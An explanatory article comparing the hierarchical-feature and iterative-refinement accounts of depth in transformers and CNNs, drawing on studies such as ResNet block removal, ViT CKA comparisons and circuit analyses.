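# Sequential refinement and hierarchical feature extraction across the layers of transformers

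## What are the two accounts of what depth does?

Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers that share one design but contain different numbers, which are set during training. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Researchers agree on the arithmetic that each layer performs but disagree about what the succession of layers achieves.

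On one account, each layer computes new and more abstract features from those below it. On the other, successive layers make small corrections to a single shared representation. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ask in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* whether extra layers let a large language model combine features into computations that a shallow one cannot perform, or simply spread the same kinds of computation over more layers. The answer also bears on practical questions, such as how many layers an engineer can remove from a model and whether a deeper model can solve problems with more steps.

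### What happens inside a layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers with a few hundred entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. From then on the model works only with these vectors, and every layer changes them. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at each position into a probability for every token that could come next.

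A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a word being a verb or a passage being in French. A single unit often responds to several unrelated properties, so researchers usually look for features as directions, which are weighted combinations of many entries of the vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, adds the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change what the model does with the corresponding property.

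Each transformer layer has two sublayers. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens that token can draw on and uses them to average vectors derived from those tokens. In a model that predicts the next word, a token can draw on itself and the tokens before it. For example, after "The cat that chased the dogs", the model has to choose between "was" and "were", and attention can carry the information that the subject is singular from "cat" to "dogs", where the model makes that choice. Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel and sums their results.

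The second sublayer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix that lengthens it, applies a simple nonlinear function (the original transformer sets negative entries to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix that restores the original length. The nonlinear step lets the MLP respond only when two features are both present, which no weighted sum can do.

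In a plain stack of layers, the output of each layer takes the place of its input. Write h(l) for the vectors that enter layer l and f for the function that the layer computes:

h(l+1) = f(h(l))

A transformer layer adds its output to its input. If a(l) is the output of the attention sublayer and m(l) the output of the MLP, the layer passes on

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

A residual connection carries h(l) past the sublayers and adds it to their outputs. The layer's contribution, as Csordás and colleagues define it, is the sum a(l) + m(l), which equals h(l+1) − h(l).

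For example, suppose a vector has one entry for "French" and one for "verb", with values (1, 0). A plain layer that outputs (0, 3) erases "French", and would have had to use some of its weights to keep it. A residual layer with the same output adds it to the input and passes on (1, 3).

In most current models the sublayers do not receive h(l) as it stands:

a(l) = Attention(Norm(h(l)))

m(l) = MLP(Norm(h(l) + a(l)))

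Norm stands for a normalisation step. Layer normalisation, the classic version, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Normalising only the input to each sublayer is called pre-norm, and it leaves the running sum unscaled. The original transformer used post-norm, which normalises after each addition and so rescales the whole sum. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes pre-norm as the present standard. Pre-norm has an advantage in training. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, under simplifying assumptions, that post-norm produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, while pre-norm does not.

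Applying the layer equation over and over gives the vectors after all L layers as one long sum:

h(L) = h(0) + a(0) + m(0) + … + a(L−1) + m(L−1)

This running sum is the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Some recent designs widen it. With hyper-connections, a model keeps several parallel streams, typically no more than four according to *GHC* (2026), and learns how to mix them between layers. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports that some frontier language models use this method. Layers in models with hyper-connections still add their outputs, but the simple sum above no longer describes these models exactly.

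The term m(7) depends on everything that layers 0 to 6 added, so a sum can contain a long chain of dependent steps. The sum therefore doesn't prove that layers merely adjust a shared estimate. An added vector puts a new feature into the stream if it points in a direction that no earlier layer used, and strengthens or weakens an existing feature if it points along a direction already in use.

### The hierarchical account and the refinement account

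On the hierarchical account, later layers compute increasingly abstract features from the features that earlier layers computed. This account depends on composition, meaning that a later layer needs an intermediate result that an earlier layer produced. It is the older view of deep learning, and textbooks still tend to begin with it.

On the refinement account, also called iterative inference, successive layers improve an estimate of the same features or of the same prediction. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed it for image networks with residual connections, and they gave it an exact form. Let S be the value that some feature finally reaches in a group of layers, and s(k) its value after the k-th layer of the group. Both vary from input to input. The layers preserve the identity of the feature if, on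 average over inputs,

E[s(k) − S] = 0

An early layer may be very wrong about a given picture, but its errors have no systematic direction. Refinement means that these errors shrink from one layer to the next.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, instead count a layer as refining if its contribution moves the representation in a direction that lowers the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. A layer that lowers the loss by writing an entirely new feature would meet this definition but not that of Greff and colleagues. Much of the apparent disagreement about refinement arises because some authors mean refining the features and others mean refining the prediction.

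Another version of refinement is ensemble averaging, in which many layers make similar, noisy contributions and their errors partly cancel, much as the average of several people's guesses tends to beat a typical single guess. Unlike a layer that corrects an earlier estimate, a layer in an ensemble does not have to read that estimate first, so the layers hardly depend on each other.

### Recognising a square

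A made-up example separates the accounts more sharply than any real network would. The task is to say whether a picture shows a square.

The first network has three layers. Layer 1 finds horizontal and vertical edges. Layer 2 marks a corner wherever the end of a horizontal edge meets the end of a vertical one. Layer 3 detects a square if there are four corners at the right distances apart. Nothing before layer 3 represents a square.

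The second network also has three layers, but its first layer already outputs a score for "square" between 0 and 1, based on a crude cue such as whether the dark area is as wide as it is tall. A clean square gets 0.6. Each of the other two layers uses the picture and the current score to halve the score's distance from the right answer, so the score rises to 0.8 and then to 0.9. A triangle might start at 0.4 and fall to 0.2 and then to 0.1. The network answers "square" whenever the final score exceeds 0.5.

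Removing layer 2 from the first network leaves layer 3 with edges but no corners, so it outputs "no" for every picture. Without layer 2, the second network's score for the clean square goes from 0.6 to 0.8, and the answer is still right. Swapping layers 2 and 3 also breaks the first network, because the search for four corners runs before any corners have been detected. The swap doesn't affect the second network, because both layers perform the same operation.

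The layer equation fits both networks, since both could have residual connections. The first would add edges and then corners to the stream alongside the picture, and the second would add corrections to one entry of the stream.

### How researchers examine a layer

Nobody designs the layers of a real transformer by hand, so researchers have to infer what each one does. Four methods recur in the evidence.

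A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on one layer's activations (the numbers the layer produces for a given input) to test whether some property can be read from them. If no weighted sum of edges is enough to identify a corner, a probe for "corner" would fail on the edge layer's output and succeed one layer later. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) stresses that a probe measures only how well a linear boundary separates the classes at that layer. It doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

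Ablation means disabling a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average over a dataset, and measuring what changes. In a transformer, setting a layer's contribution to zero gives h(l+1) = h(l), so the layer's input passes through unchanged. In a plain stack of layers without residual connections, setting a layer's output to zero would erase the entire representation.

Activation patching tests what an activation causes by replacing it with the corresponding activation from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates the method with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If inserting an activation from the first run into the second shifts the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was enough to convey the difference between the landmarks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*,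 prefer the method to ablation because it is more selective. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so the comparison excludes the components that handle those shared aspects.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, Q, is from another, P. It is the sum of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x, and it is zero when P and Q are the same. If we read each score in the second toy network as a probability and use natural logarithms, the divergence from the final 0.9 is about 0.23 after layer 1, 0.04 after layer 2 and zero after layer 3. A similar steady decline in a language model would suggest that its layers refine a prediction.

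### What each account predicts

| Test | Hierarchical account | Refinement account |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a layer | Severe damage wherever later layers need its features | Slight damage, since the other layers still make most of the correction |
| Swapping neighbouring layers | Failure if one needs the other's result | Little change |
| Matching features across layers | New features appear with depth and have no earlier counterpart | The same features recur, with more accurate values |
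| Giving the model harder inputs | Problems with more steps use more layers, and later steps fall in later layers | Unclear inputs need more correction; the number of steps matters little |
| Adding layers | New kinds of features and longer chains of steps | The same work in smaller steps, with shrinking gains |

All five tests are imperfect. The most popular is removing a layer. Greff and colleagues explain the reasoning behind it, which is that a layer given features it never received in training should produce nonsense. But a residual connection limits the damage, because everything the other layers wrote remains in place. Suppose the first toy network could also recognise circles. Without its corner layer, it would fail on squares but do as well as before on circles, so an average over many pictures could make the damage look small. For this reason, Csordás and colleagues record the largest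 effect of skipping a layer across inputs and tokens, since an average would hide a layer that serves only an occasional deep computation.

Redundancy also makes it hard to interpret the effect of removing a layer. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a pair of components to a logic gate. An AND gate needs both components, so breaking either one changes the output, while an OR gate needs only one, so breaking one changes nothing even if it was doing the job. If removing a layer does no harm, the layer may have done very little, or another layer may have compensated for its loss.

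Swapping layers can also miss a hierarchy. If one layer finds the left-hand corners of a shape and the next finds the right-hand ones, they can trade places without harm, although both belong to a hierarchy. Matching features across layers doesn't separate the two accounts either, because the residual connection carries every feature forward unless a layer cancels it, so features should persist under both. Evidence for refinement would be that later layers keep changing a feature's value and bring it closer to its final one.

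Whether a harder input needs more steps depends on what makes it hard. If four small squares form the corners of a large one, the first toy network would need a fourth layer, because it has to detect the small squares before it can combine them. A smudged square needs no extra step, but it can still make use of depth. In the second network, it might start at 0.3, below the threshold, and rise to 0.65 at layer 2. Csordás and colleagues state the stricter hierarchical prediction that if a model breaks a problem into parts, the later parts should run in later layers, where the results of the earlier parts are available.

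The last test is about the trend across models as layers are added. With more layers, a hierarchical network could compute features that it couldn't before. A refining network would also improve, but by less with each added layer. In the toy case, a fourth layer raises the score only from 0.9 to 0.95. In pure ensemble averaging with independent errors, halving the typical error takes four times as many layers.

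### How both can be true

The two accounts are compatible unless every layer must do the same kind of work. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, describe iterative inference and a "circuit hypothesis" as "non-competing". On the circuit hypothesis, components play specialised roles along distinct pathways. One range of layers might build new features while another refines the prediction. A single layer might also do both, with one attention head supplying an intermediate result and the MLP adjusting a score.

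Both accounts can also hold in the same network at different scales. Greff and colleagues kept the idea of levels of abstraction but dropped the assumption that each layer forms its own level. They quote a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues on the point that the chain of computations behind a concept may be much longer than the chain of concepts. For example, the first toy network could have twelve layers instead, with four for edges, then four for corners, then four for squares. The first layer of each group would make a rough estimate that the other three improve. Two neighbouring layers within a group would look like refinement, while layers 2 and 10 would look like a hierarchy. Removing layer 6 alone would make the corners a little less accurate, while removing layers 5 to 8 together would leave no corners at all.

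## How do image networks build up features, with and without convolution?

The hierarchical account grew out of image recognition, which relied on convolutional neural networks (CNNs) for most of the 2010s. A CNN is usually described as detecting edges in its first layers, then wheels and windows, and whole cars in its last layers. But each extra layer adds a nonlinear step and usually also widens the part of the picture that a unit can respond to. Later features might therefore be more complex because they result from more steps, or merely because they cover more of the picture.

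Two other kinds of network help separate these effects. BagNets are about as deep as a standard CNN but respond only to small patches of the image, while vision transformers can combine information from the whole image in their first layer.

### Why early convolutional layers are local

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products and a constant, and sets negative totals to zero. For example, a 3×3 filter with positive weights in its top row and negative weights in its bottom row gives a high output wherever a bright area lies above a dark one. The outputs form a new grid, called a channel, that marks where this kind of edge occurs. A layer has many filters, and each filter in the next layer combines all the channels from the previous layer. Since the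 weights are the same at every position, a network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner detects it everywhere.

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the picture that can affect its value. With 3×3 filters, a unit in layer 1 depends on a square 3 pixels across. A unit in layer 2 combines a 3×3 block of layer-1 units, and the outer ones reach one pixel further on each side, so its field is 5 pixels across. If the filter moves one pixel at a time, every layer adds two pixels, and after L layers the width is

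r(L) = 2L + 1

Ten layers cover 21 pixels. A network of this kind would need 112 layers to span a picture 224 pixels wide, a common input size.

Real networks get there sooner by downsampling. A filter with a stride of 2 skips every other position, which halves the width of the grid. Pooling has a similar effect. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, usually also with a stride of 2. Afterwards, neighbouring units stand for points further apart in the picture, so the next filter reaches further. Let k be the width of a filter or pooling window, s its stride, and j the distance in pixels between neighbouring units. Then

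r(l) = r(l−1) + (k(l) − 1) · j(l−1)

j(l) = j(l−1) · s(l)

with r(0) = j(0) = 1. One well-studied eight-layer CNN starts with 7×7 filters at stride 2, which gives a field of 7 pixels and a spacing of 2. It then applies 3×3 pooling at stride 2, so the field grows to 7 + 2·2 = 11 pixels and the spacing to 4. A 3×3 filter at that point adds 8 pixels to the field instead of 2.

A first-layer unit in this network cannot learn to detect a dog, because it receives input from only 7 pixels. The wiring makes early layers local regardless of training, so finding edge detectors there is weak evidence for the hierarchical account. A late-layer unit has a receptive field wide enough to use the whole picture, but after training it may still depend on only a small part of it.

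### What the units respond to

The eight-layer network comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which Zeiler and Fergus found a way to show which part of a picture excites a unit in any layer. They trained the network on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. After running a picture through it, they set every activation in a layer to zero except one, then worked backwards to the pixels. Max pooling discards information, so they recorded the position of each maximum and put the values back there. They reversed each convolution by applying the same filters flipped vertically and horizontally.

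They did this for the nine strongest activations of each channel they examined. Channels in layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, and those in layer 3 to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to text. Layer 4 channels were more specific to particular classes, responding to features such as dog faces and birds' legs, while layer 5 channels responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses. One layer 5 channel responded to photographs that seemed unrelated, and the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass in their backgrounds. Deeper layers were also less sensitive to position. A small shift or rotation of a picture changed the first layer's activations a great deal and the top layer's far less.

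Zeiler and Fergus also moved a grey square across each picture to test which parts the network's answer depended on. Hiding a Pomeranian's face reduced both the activity of the strongest layer-5 channel and the probability of "Pomeranian". In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to lettering, but the answer depended more on the wheel, so a feature that responds strongly may still matter little to the output.

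*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) points out that these reconstructions depend on the positions of the maxima recorded from one particular picture, so they do not directly show what a unit has learned. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) adds that deciding what a reconstruction depicts is subjective. More fundamentally, finding dog faces in layer 4 and textures in layer 3 does not establish that the network builds the faces from the textures.

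### How a network assembles a car detector

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the weights between units, mostly in InceptionV1, a CNN from Google with about 10,000 units. They first identified what individual units respond to, partly by collecting the photographs that activate each unit most and partly by feature visualisation, which changes an arbitrary starting picture step by step to raise the unit's activation. Once they knew what two connected units detect, they could interpret the weight between them.

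One unit in a middle-to-late layer detects cars. Like every unit in a convolutional layer, it computes

car(x, y) = max(0, Σ w_f(dx, dy) · a_f(x+dx, y+dy) + b)

where a_f is the activation of feature f in the previous layer, w_f is the grid of weights that connects this feature to the car unit, and b is a constant. The sum runs over all features and over all positions (dx, dy) in the filter. Its main inputs are detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows excite the car unit when they lie towards the top of the filter, and wheels do so when they lie towards the bottom.

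In a simplified example with made-up weights, a window counts +1 in the top half and −1 in the bottom half, a wheel counts the reverse, a car body counts +1 anywhere, and b = −2. An upright car gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. An upside-down car gives −1 − 1 + 1 − 2 = −3, so the unit outputs zero. A body with wheels but no windows also gives zero, since 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The unit responds only if an earlier layer has found all three parts in the right arrangement, which is composition as defined above.

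Olah and colleagues found that in the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping it in a unit of its own. They call this superposition and suggest that it saves units, since a later layer can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear in the same picture. A researcher who compared the layers unit by unit might wrongly conclude that the car feature had disappeared.

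A larger circuit, spanning four layers, detects dog heads. It has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads that inhibit each other, and later units respond to both. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reports that removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck made the network misclassify animals that face right. This is better evidence of a hierarchy than a drop in average accuracy, because it is the specific failure we would expect if the circuit works as described.

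The circuit for curves looks more like refinement. A curve detector in one layer gets its main input from line detectors and cruder curve detectors in the layer before. Olah and colleagues show the 5×5 grid of weights between a crude detector and a full one of the same orientation. The positive weights form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them, so the full detector responds where several crude detections line up along one arc. Crude detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it. Both layers represent the same property, but the second does so more reliably. Later detectors for circles and spirals use the result. As a check on this reading of the weights, *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a network with weights set by hand on the same principles. Its curve units respond to artificial curves in approximately the same way as the learned ones.

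Such circuits show that InceptionV1 contains a hierarchy, but not how much of the network belongs to it. Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. Some units respond to unrelated things, such as one that detects cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers are still working on the later layers. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to these layers. Sparse autoencoders are models trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions that are easier to interpret.

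### Texture and small patches

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, challenged the usual description of CNNs, which they call the shape hypothesis. They made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin, and asked people and CNNs to assign each to one of 16 categories. The table gives shape matches as a share of all answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

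| Observer | Answers that matched the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The figures leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks, but the gap is still very large. GoogLeNet, which chose the texture more than two thirds of the time, is the same network as InceptionV1, which has circuits for the arrangement of heads and necks. These findings are compatible because the output combines evidence from many features, and texture can outweigh a shape that the network has detected correctly.

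The bias depends on the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture almost useless as a cue, and trained a ResNet-50 on the results. Its share of shape answers rose to 81%. So the same architecture can learn to use shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet does little to encourage this.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured how well a network can classify images from small patches alone. Their BagNets are ResNet-50s in which 1×1 filters replace many of the 3×3 ones. A 1×1 filter combines the channels at a single position, so k − 1 is zero in the formula above and the receptive field doesn't grow. A BagNet keeps most of ResNet-50's nonlinear steps, but its units cover at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, depending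 on the version. It scores every patch for every class and averages each class's scores over the patches, so the arrangement of the patches doesn't affect the result.

With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the right class was among the model's top five predictions for 87.6% of the ImageNet test images. Patches of 17 × 17 pixels gave 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the CNN that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 93%. The BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, from patches showing fingers against a greenish background, because many photographs of tench show an angler holding up the catch.

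Standard CNNs also rely partly on local evidence. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures to destroy the overall shape but keep the local textures, the accuracy of VGG-16 fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. In another test, they hid several separate patches, one at a time and then all together. If a network only adds up local evidence, the effects of hiding each patch should sum to the effect of hiding them all. This was nearly true for VGG-16 when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks departed further from simple addition, which suggests that they use the relations between distant parts of the image.

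Small patches are also not enough when texture is uninformative. On the repainted pictures, Geirhos and colleagues obtained 79.0% with a ResNet-50 but only 48.9% with a BagNet limited to 33-pixel patches, although both had trained on such pictures. Researchers are still trying to make CNNs rely more on shape, for example by changing the pooling step (*Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, 2026).

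These results are evidence against one version of the hierarchical account, in which layers detect the parts of an object and then the whole object. They are weaker evidence against the general claim that later layers compute new features from earlier ones. A BagNet uses dozens of layers to process a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so depth evidently has uses besides combining distant parts of an image. The cue it uses to recognize a fish, fingers against a background, is also a combination of simpler features.

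### Vision transformers and how to compare their layers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and applies the same kind of layers as a language model. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Every patch can attend to every other in the first layer, so the receptive field already spans the whole picture. The model doesn't downsample, and its vectors keep the same length throughout. Many ViTs add a class token, an extra vector that gathers information from the patches and determines the answer. If features in CNNs became more complex only because receptive fields grow, features in a ViT should not become more complex from layer to layer.

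In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared four ViTs with two ResNets, which are CNNs with residual connections. Most of the models were trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million pictures. They mainly used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities between pictures in one layer match those in another.

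CKA starts from the activations of the two layers on the same m pictures, written as matrices X and Y with one row per picture. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ contain an entry for every pair of pictures, which is high when their activation vectors point in similar directions. Subtracting the means of the rows and columns gives the centred matrices K′ and L′. CKA then treats each as one long vector and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

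CKA = (K′ · L′) / (‖K′‖ ‖L′‖)

The dot multiplies matching entries and adds the products, and the bars denote length. The score is 1 if both layers have the same pattern of similarities and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Rotating a layer's activations, reordering its units or multiplying all the activations by a constant doesn't change the score. The layers can have different widths and belong to different networks.

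Suppose a network is shown four pictures: a red cat, a red dog, a blue cat and a blue dog. Layer A represents only colour, with the values (1, 1, −1, −1), and layer B represents only the animal, with the values (1, −1, 1, −1). The CKA between A and B is 0. Layer C has one unit for each property, with the same values as A and B. Its CKA with layer A is about 0.71, because it groups the pictures partly by colour and partly by animal.

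### Why the layers of a ViT resemble each other

In the ResNets, early layers resembled each other and so did late layers, but the two groups had much less in common. Similarity was far more uniform in the ViTs, where even low and high layers had a lot in common. Raghu and colleagues also compared the two architectures directly and found that the ViT needed only roughly its lowest quarter of layers to reach representations similar to those in the lower half of the ResNet. The last third of the ViT did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet, probably because these layers work mainly on the class token.

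One cause is early access to distant patches. For each attention head, Raghu and colleagues averaged the distance between a patch and the positions it attends to, weighted by attention, over 5,000 images. The lowest layers had both local and global heads, while the highest layers had only global heads. The outputs of the most local heads were the most similar to early ResNet layers, and the similarity fell steadily as heads with a longer reach were included. A ViT therefore computes some of the same early features as a CNN, along with others that no early convolutional layer could compute.

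The ViT architecture does not require local heads. Large ViTs trained only on ImageNet, which is much smaller than JFT-300M, did not develop them in their early layers and performed much worse. With enough data, ViTs learned the locality that is built into CNNs. This is stronger support for a local first stage than the early layers of a CNN can give, because those layers are local by design. These results also fit the wider finding, summarised in *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025), that CNNs tend to do better than ViTs when training data are scarce.

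The other cause is the residual (or skip) connections. ResNets have them too, but a ResNet changes its grid size and number of channels at several points, whereas a ViT can keep the same number of dimensions in each vector from the first layer to the last. Raghu and colleagues measured the influence of these connections by dividing the norm of the vector carried by the connection by the norm of the sublayer's output. The ratio was higher in the ViT than in the ResNet throughout. In the first half of the ViT, the class token changed relatively little while the patch tokens changed more, and in the second half this pattern reversed.

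A high ratio only suggests that the residual connections make the layers similar. To test this, Raghu and colleagues trained several ViTs from scratch, each without the residual connections in one chosen block. In each model, the layers before that block still resembled each other, as did the layers after it, but the two groups had almost no similarity to each other. Performance dropped by about 4% when the block was in the middle of the network. So most of the resemblance between early and late layers comes from copying through these connections, and a ViT can recognise pictures nearly as well without them in one block. The experiment differs from ablating a trained network because each ViT could adapt to the missing connections during training.

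Copying also preserves information about position. In the final layer of a ViT with a class token, the vector for an interior patch still resembled that patch of the input more than any other, while vectors in a ResNet resembled a broad area of the input. This localisation depends partly on how the model produces its answer, since a ViT that averages all its patch vectors, as a ResNet does, lost much of it.

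The CKA similarity between neighbouring blocks also depends on how the blocks are connected in a generative model. *All are Worth Words* (2022) examines a ViT that generates images by removing noise, with long connections from early blocks to late ones. Neighbouring blocks had similar representations when the model added the early vectors to the late ones or had no long connections. Their representations had little in common when the model instead joined the two vectors end to end and passed them through a learned matrix.

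### What CKA misses

Uniform similarity is weak evidence for refinement, as the example with cats and dogs shows. Suppose that a residual network starts with colour at three times its former strength, (3, 3, −3, −3), and a later layer adds the animal at the original strength. The network did not represent the animal before, yet the CKA between the representations before and after that layer is 0.99. The score depends mostly on whatever varies most across pictures, which in a residual stream may be information that earlier layers wrote and no later layer erased. A layer's contribution can therefore barely change the score even when it determines the network's answer.

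Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that CKA reduces a whole comparison to one number and that finer methods might reveal more. CKA also doesn't show whether later layers use what they share with earlier ones, or whether the network needs a given layer, and experiments that remove layers give very different results for VGG and ResNet. Two layers with a high score may also perform different operations, although other researchers have rebuilt vision transformers from a few repeated blocks.

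Studies of individual features find more change with depth. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) took features from sparse autoencoders in three ViTs and labelled 200 per layer, about 6,600 in all. Low-level features such as colour appeared mainly in the early layers, and objects became more common in the later ones. Many features, including edges, curves and coarse textures, resembled those of CNNs. The middle layers were harder to interpret, with features such as vanishing points and the narrow space between two objects, which do not fit easily on a scale from simple to abstract. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) applies feature visualisation to CNNs and ViTs and also reports a progression with depth in both, though it relies on the same kind of visual judgement as the early work on CNNs.

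Features in ViTs may progress through fewer distinct levels. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches for pictures that produce an equivalent response in an output unit but differ as much as possible at a chosen level of the network. For a ViT, searches at the middle and high levels produced remarkably similar pictures, which people could interpret more easily than those from a pixel-level search. The paper takes this as a sign that ViTs are less strictly hierarchical than CNNs.

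Comparisons with the human brain have not settled where the two architectures differ. According to *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026), earlier research matched networks to brain scans that are too slow to follow visual processing millisecond by millisecond. The most comprehensive of these comparisons also used only the layer of each network that best predicted a brain region, which leaves out how the match changes from layer to layer.

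## Why did residual networks cast doubt on one level of abstraction per layer?

By 2015 the best CNNs for ImageNet had between 16 and 30 layers, and adding more made them worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that a plain CNN with 34 layers misclassified 28.5% of ImageNet's validation pictures, compared with 27.9% for one with 18 layers. The deeper network also made more errors on its training pictures, so overfitting was not the cause. In principle it could have copied the shallower network and used its 16 extra layers to pass their input on unchanged, but training did not find this solution. Residual connections make it easier to find, because a layer only has to output zero for its input to pass on unchanged. With them, the error fell from 27.9% at 18 layers to 25.0% at 34, and He and colleagues also trained networks of 152 layers.

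"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" credited its results to the depth of the representations, which fits the hierarchical account. But its deepest ImageNet network had 152 layers, and it is hard to name that many levels of abstraction between an edge and a dog. The paper's comparison of ResNets with 20, 56 and 110 layers also suggested another use of depth, because each layer changed the signal less in the deeper networks.

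### Removing and reordering blocks

A ResNet consists of blocks, each with two or three convolutional layers and one residual connection around them. The blocks form stages. The grid size and number of channels stay the same within a stage, and the network shrinks the grid and adds channels at the start of the next one.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested whether a residual network needs all its blocks. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and compared a 110-layer ResNet, which has 54 blocks, with a 15-layer version of VGG, a plain CNN. Removing any one layer from the VGG network raised its error to about 90%, no better than guessing. Removing a block from the ResNet, but keeping its residual connection, made no noticeable difference for most blocks, though removing one that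 shrinks the grid made a modest difference. A 200-layer ResNet for ImageNet behaved similarly. Veit and colleagues had not dropped any blocks during training, so the networks had no chance to adapt to missing ones.

If every block formed its own level of abstraction, the ResNet should have failed too. But the collapse of VGG is weaker evidence for such levels than it may seem, because in a plain network channel 5 of one layer need not represent the same feature as channel 5 of the next. A layer that receives its input from a different predecessor would therefore fail even if both predecessors' features were equally abstract.

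Removing more blocks at random raised the error gradually. Without 10 of its 54 blocks, the ResNet's error was around 20%, roughly three times its usual level, and without 20 its performance dropped severely. Veit and colleagues also swapped random pairs of blocks, and the error again rose smoothly as the order moved further from the original. But they swapped only blocks of matching dimensions and left the grid-shrinking blocks in place, so a late stage never ran before an early one. The experiment is therefore evidence against a strict order within a stage, but it doesn't test the order of the stages. Researchers have since tried both experiments on language models, which usually have no such stages.

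### Eight paths through three blocks

Veit and colleagues explained these results by treating a ResNet as a collection of paths. Let f1, f2 and f3 be the functions that three successive blocks compute. Each block adds its output to its input, so

h(3) = h(2) + f3(h(2))

Substituting the same formula for h(2) and then for h(1) gives

h(3) = h(0) + f1(h(0)) + f2(h(0) + f1(h(0))) + f3(h(0) + f1(h(0)) + f2(h(0) + f1(h(0))))

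At each block, the data can go through the function or skip it via the residual connection, so three blocks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths.

| Blocks on the path | Routes | Number of paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight from input to output | 1 |
| 1 | f1; f2; f3 | 3 |
| 2 | f1 then f2; f1 then f3; f2 then f3 | 3 |
| 3 | f1 then f2 then f3 | 1 |

Each block doubles the number of paths, so removing one eliminates half of them. A plain network has only one path, through all the layers, so removing any layer breaks it. Veit and colleagues concluded that a ResNet behaves like an ensemble of many shallower networks, which is the version of refinement called ensemble averaging above.

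However, a reviewer for NIPS (2016), the conference that accepted the paper, pointed out that the sum over paths equals the network's output only if the blocks are linear. Suppose two blocks both compute f(x) = x² and h(0) = 1. Adding each block's result to its input gives 1 + 1 = 2 after the first block and 2 + 4 = 6 after the second. But each of the four separate paths gives 1, for a total of 4.

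Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derived an expansion that also holds for nonlinear blocks. They multiply each block's output by a factor λ and sort the resulting terms by powers of λ:

h(n) = h(0) + λ Σ f_i(h(0)) + λ² Σ f_j′(h(0)) f_i(h(0)) + …

The last sum covers all pairs in which block i comes before block j. The derivative f_j′ measures how the output of block j responds to a small change in its input. In the example, λ = 1 and f′(1) = 2, so the terms written out add up to 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and the omitted terms add the remaining 1.

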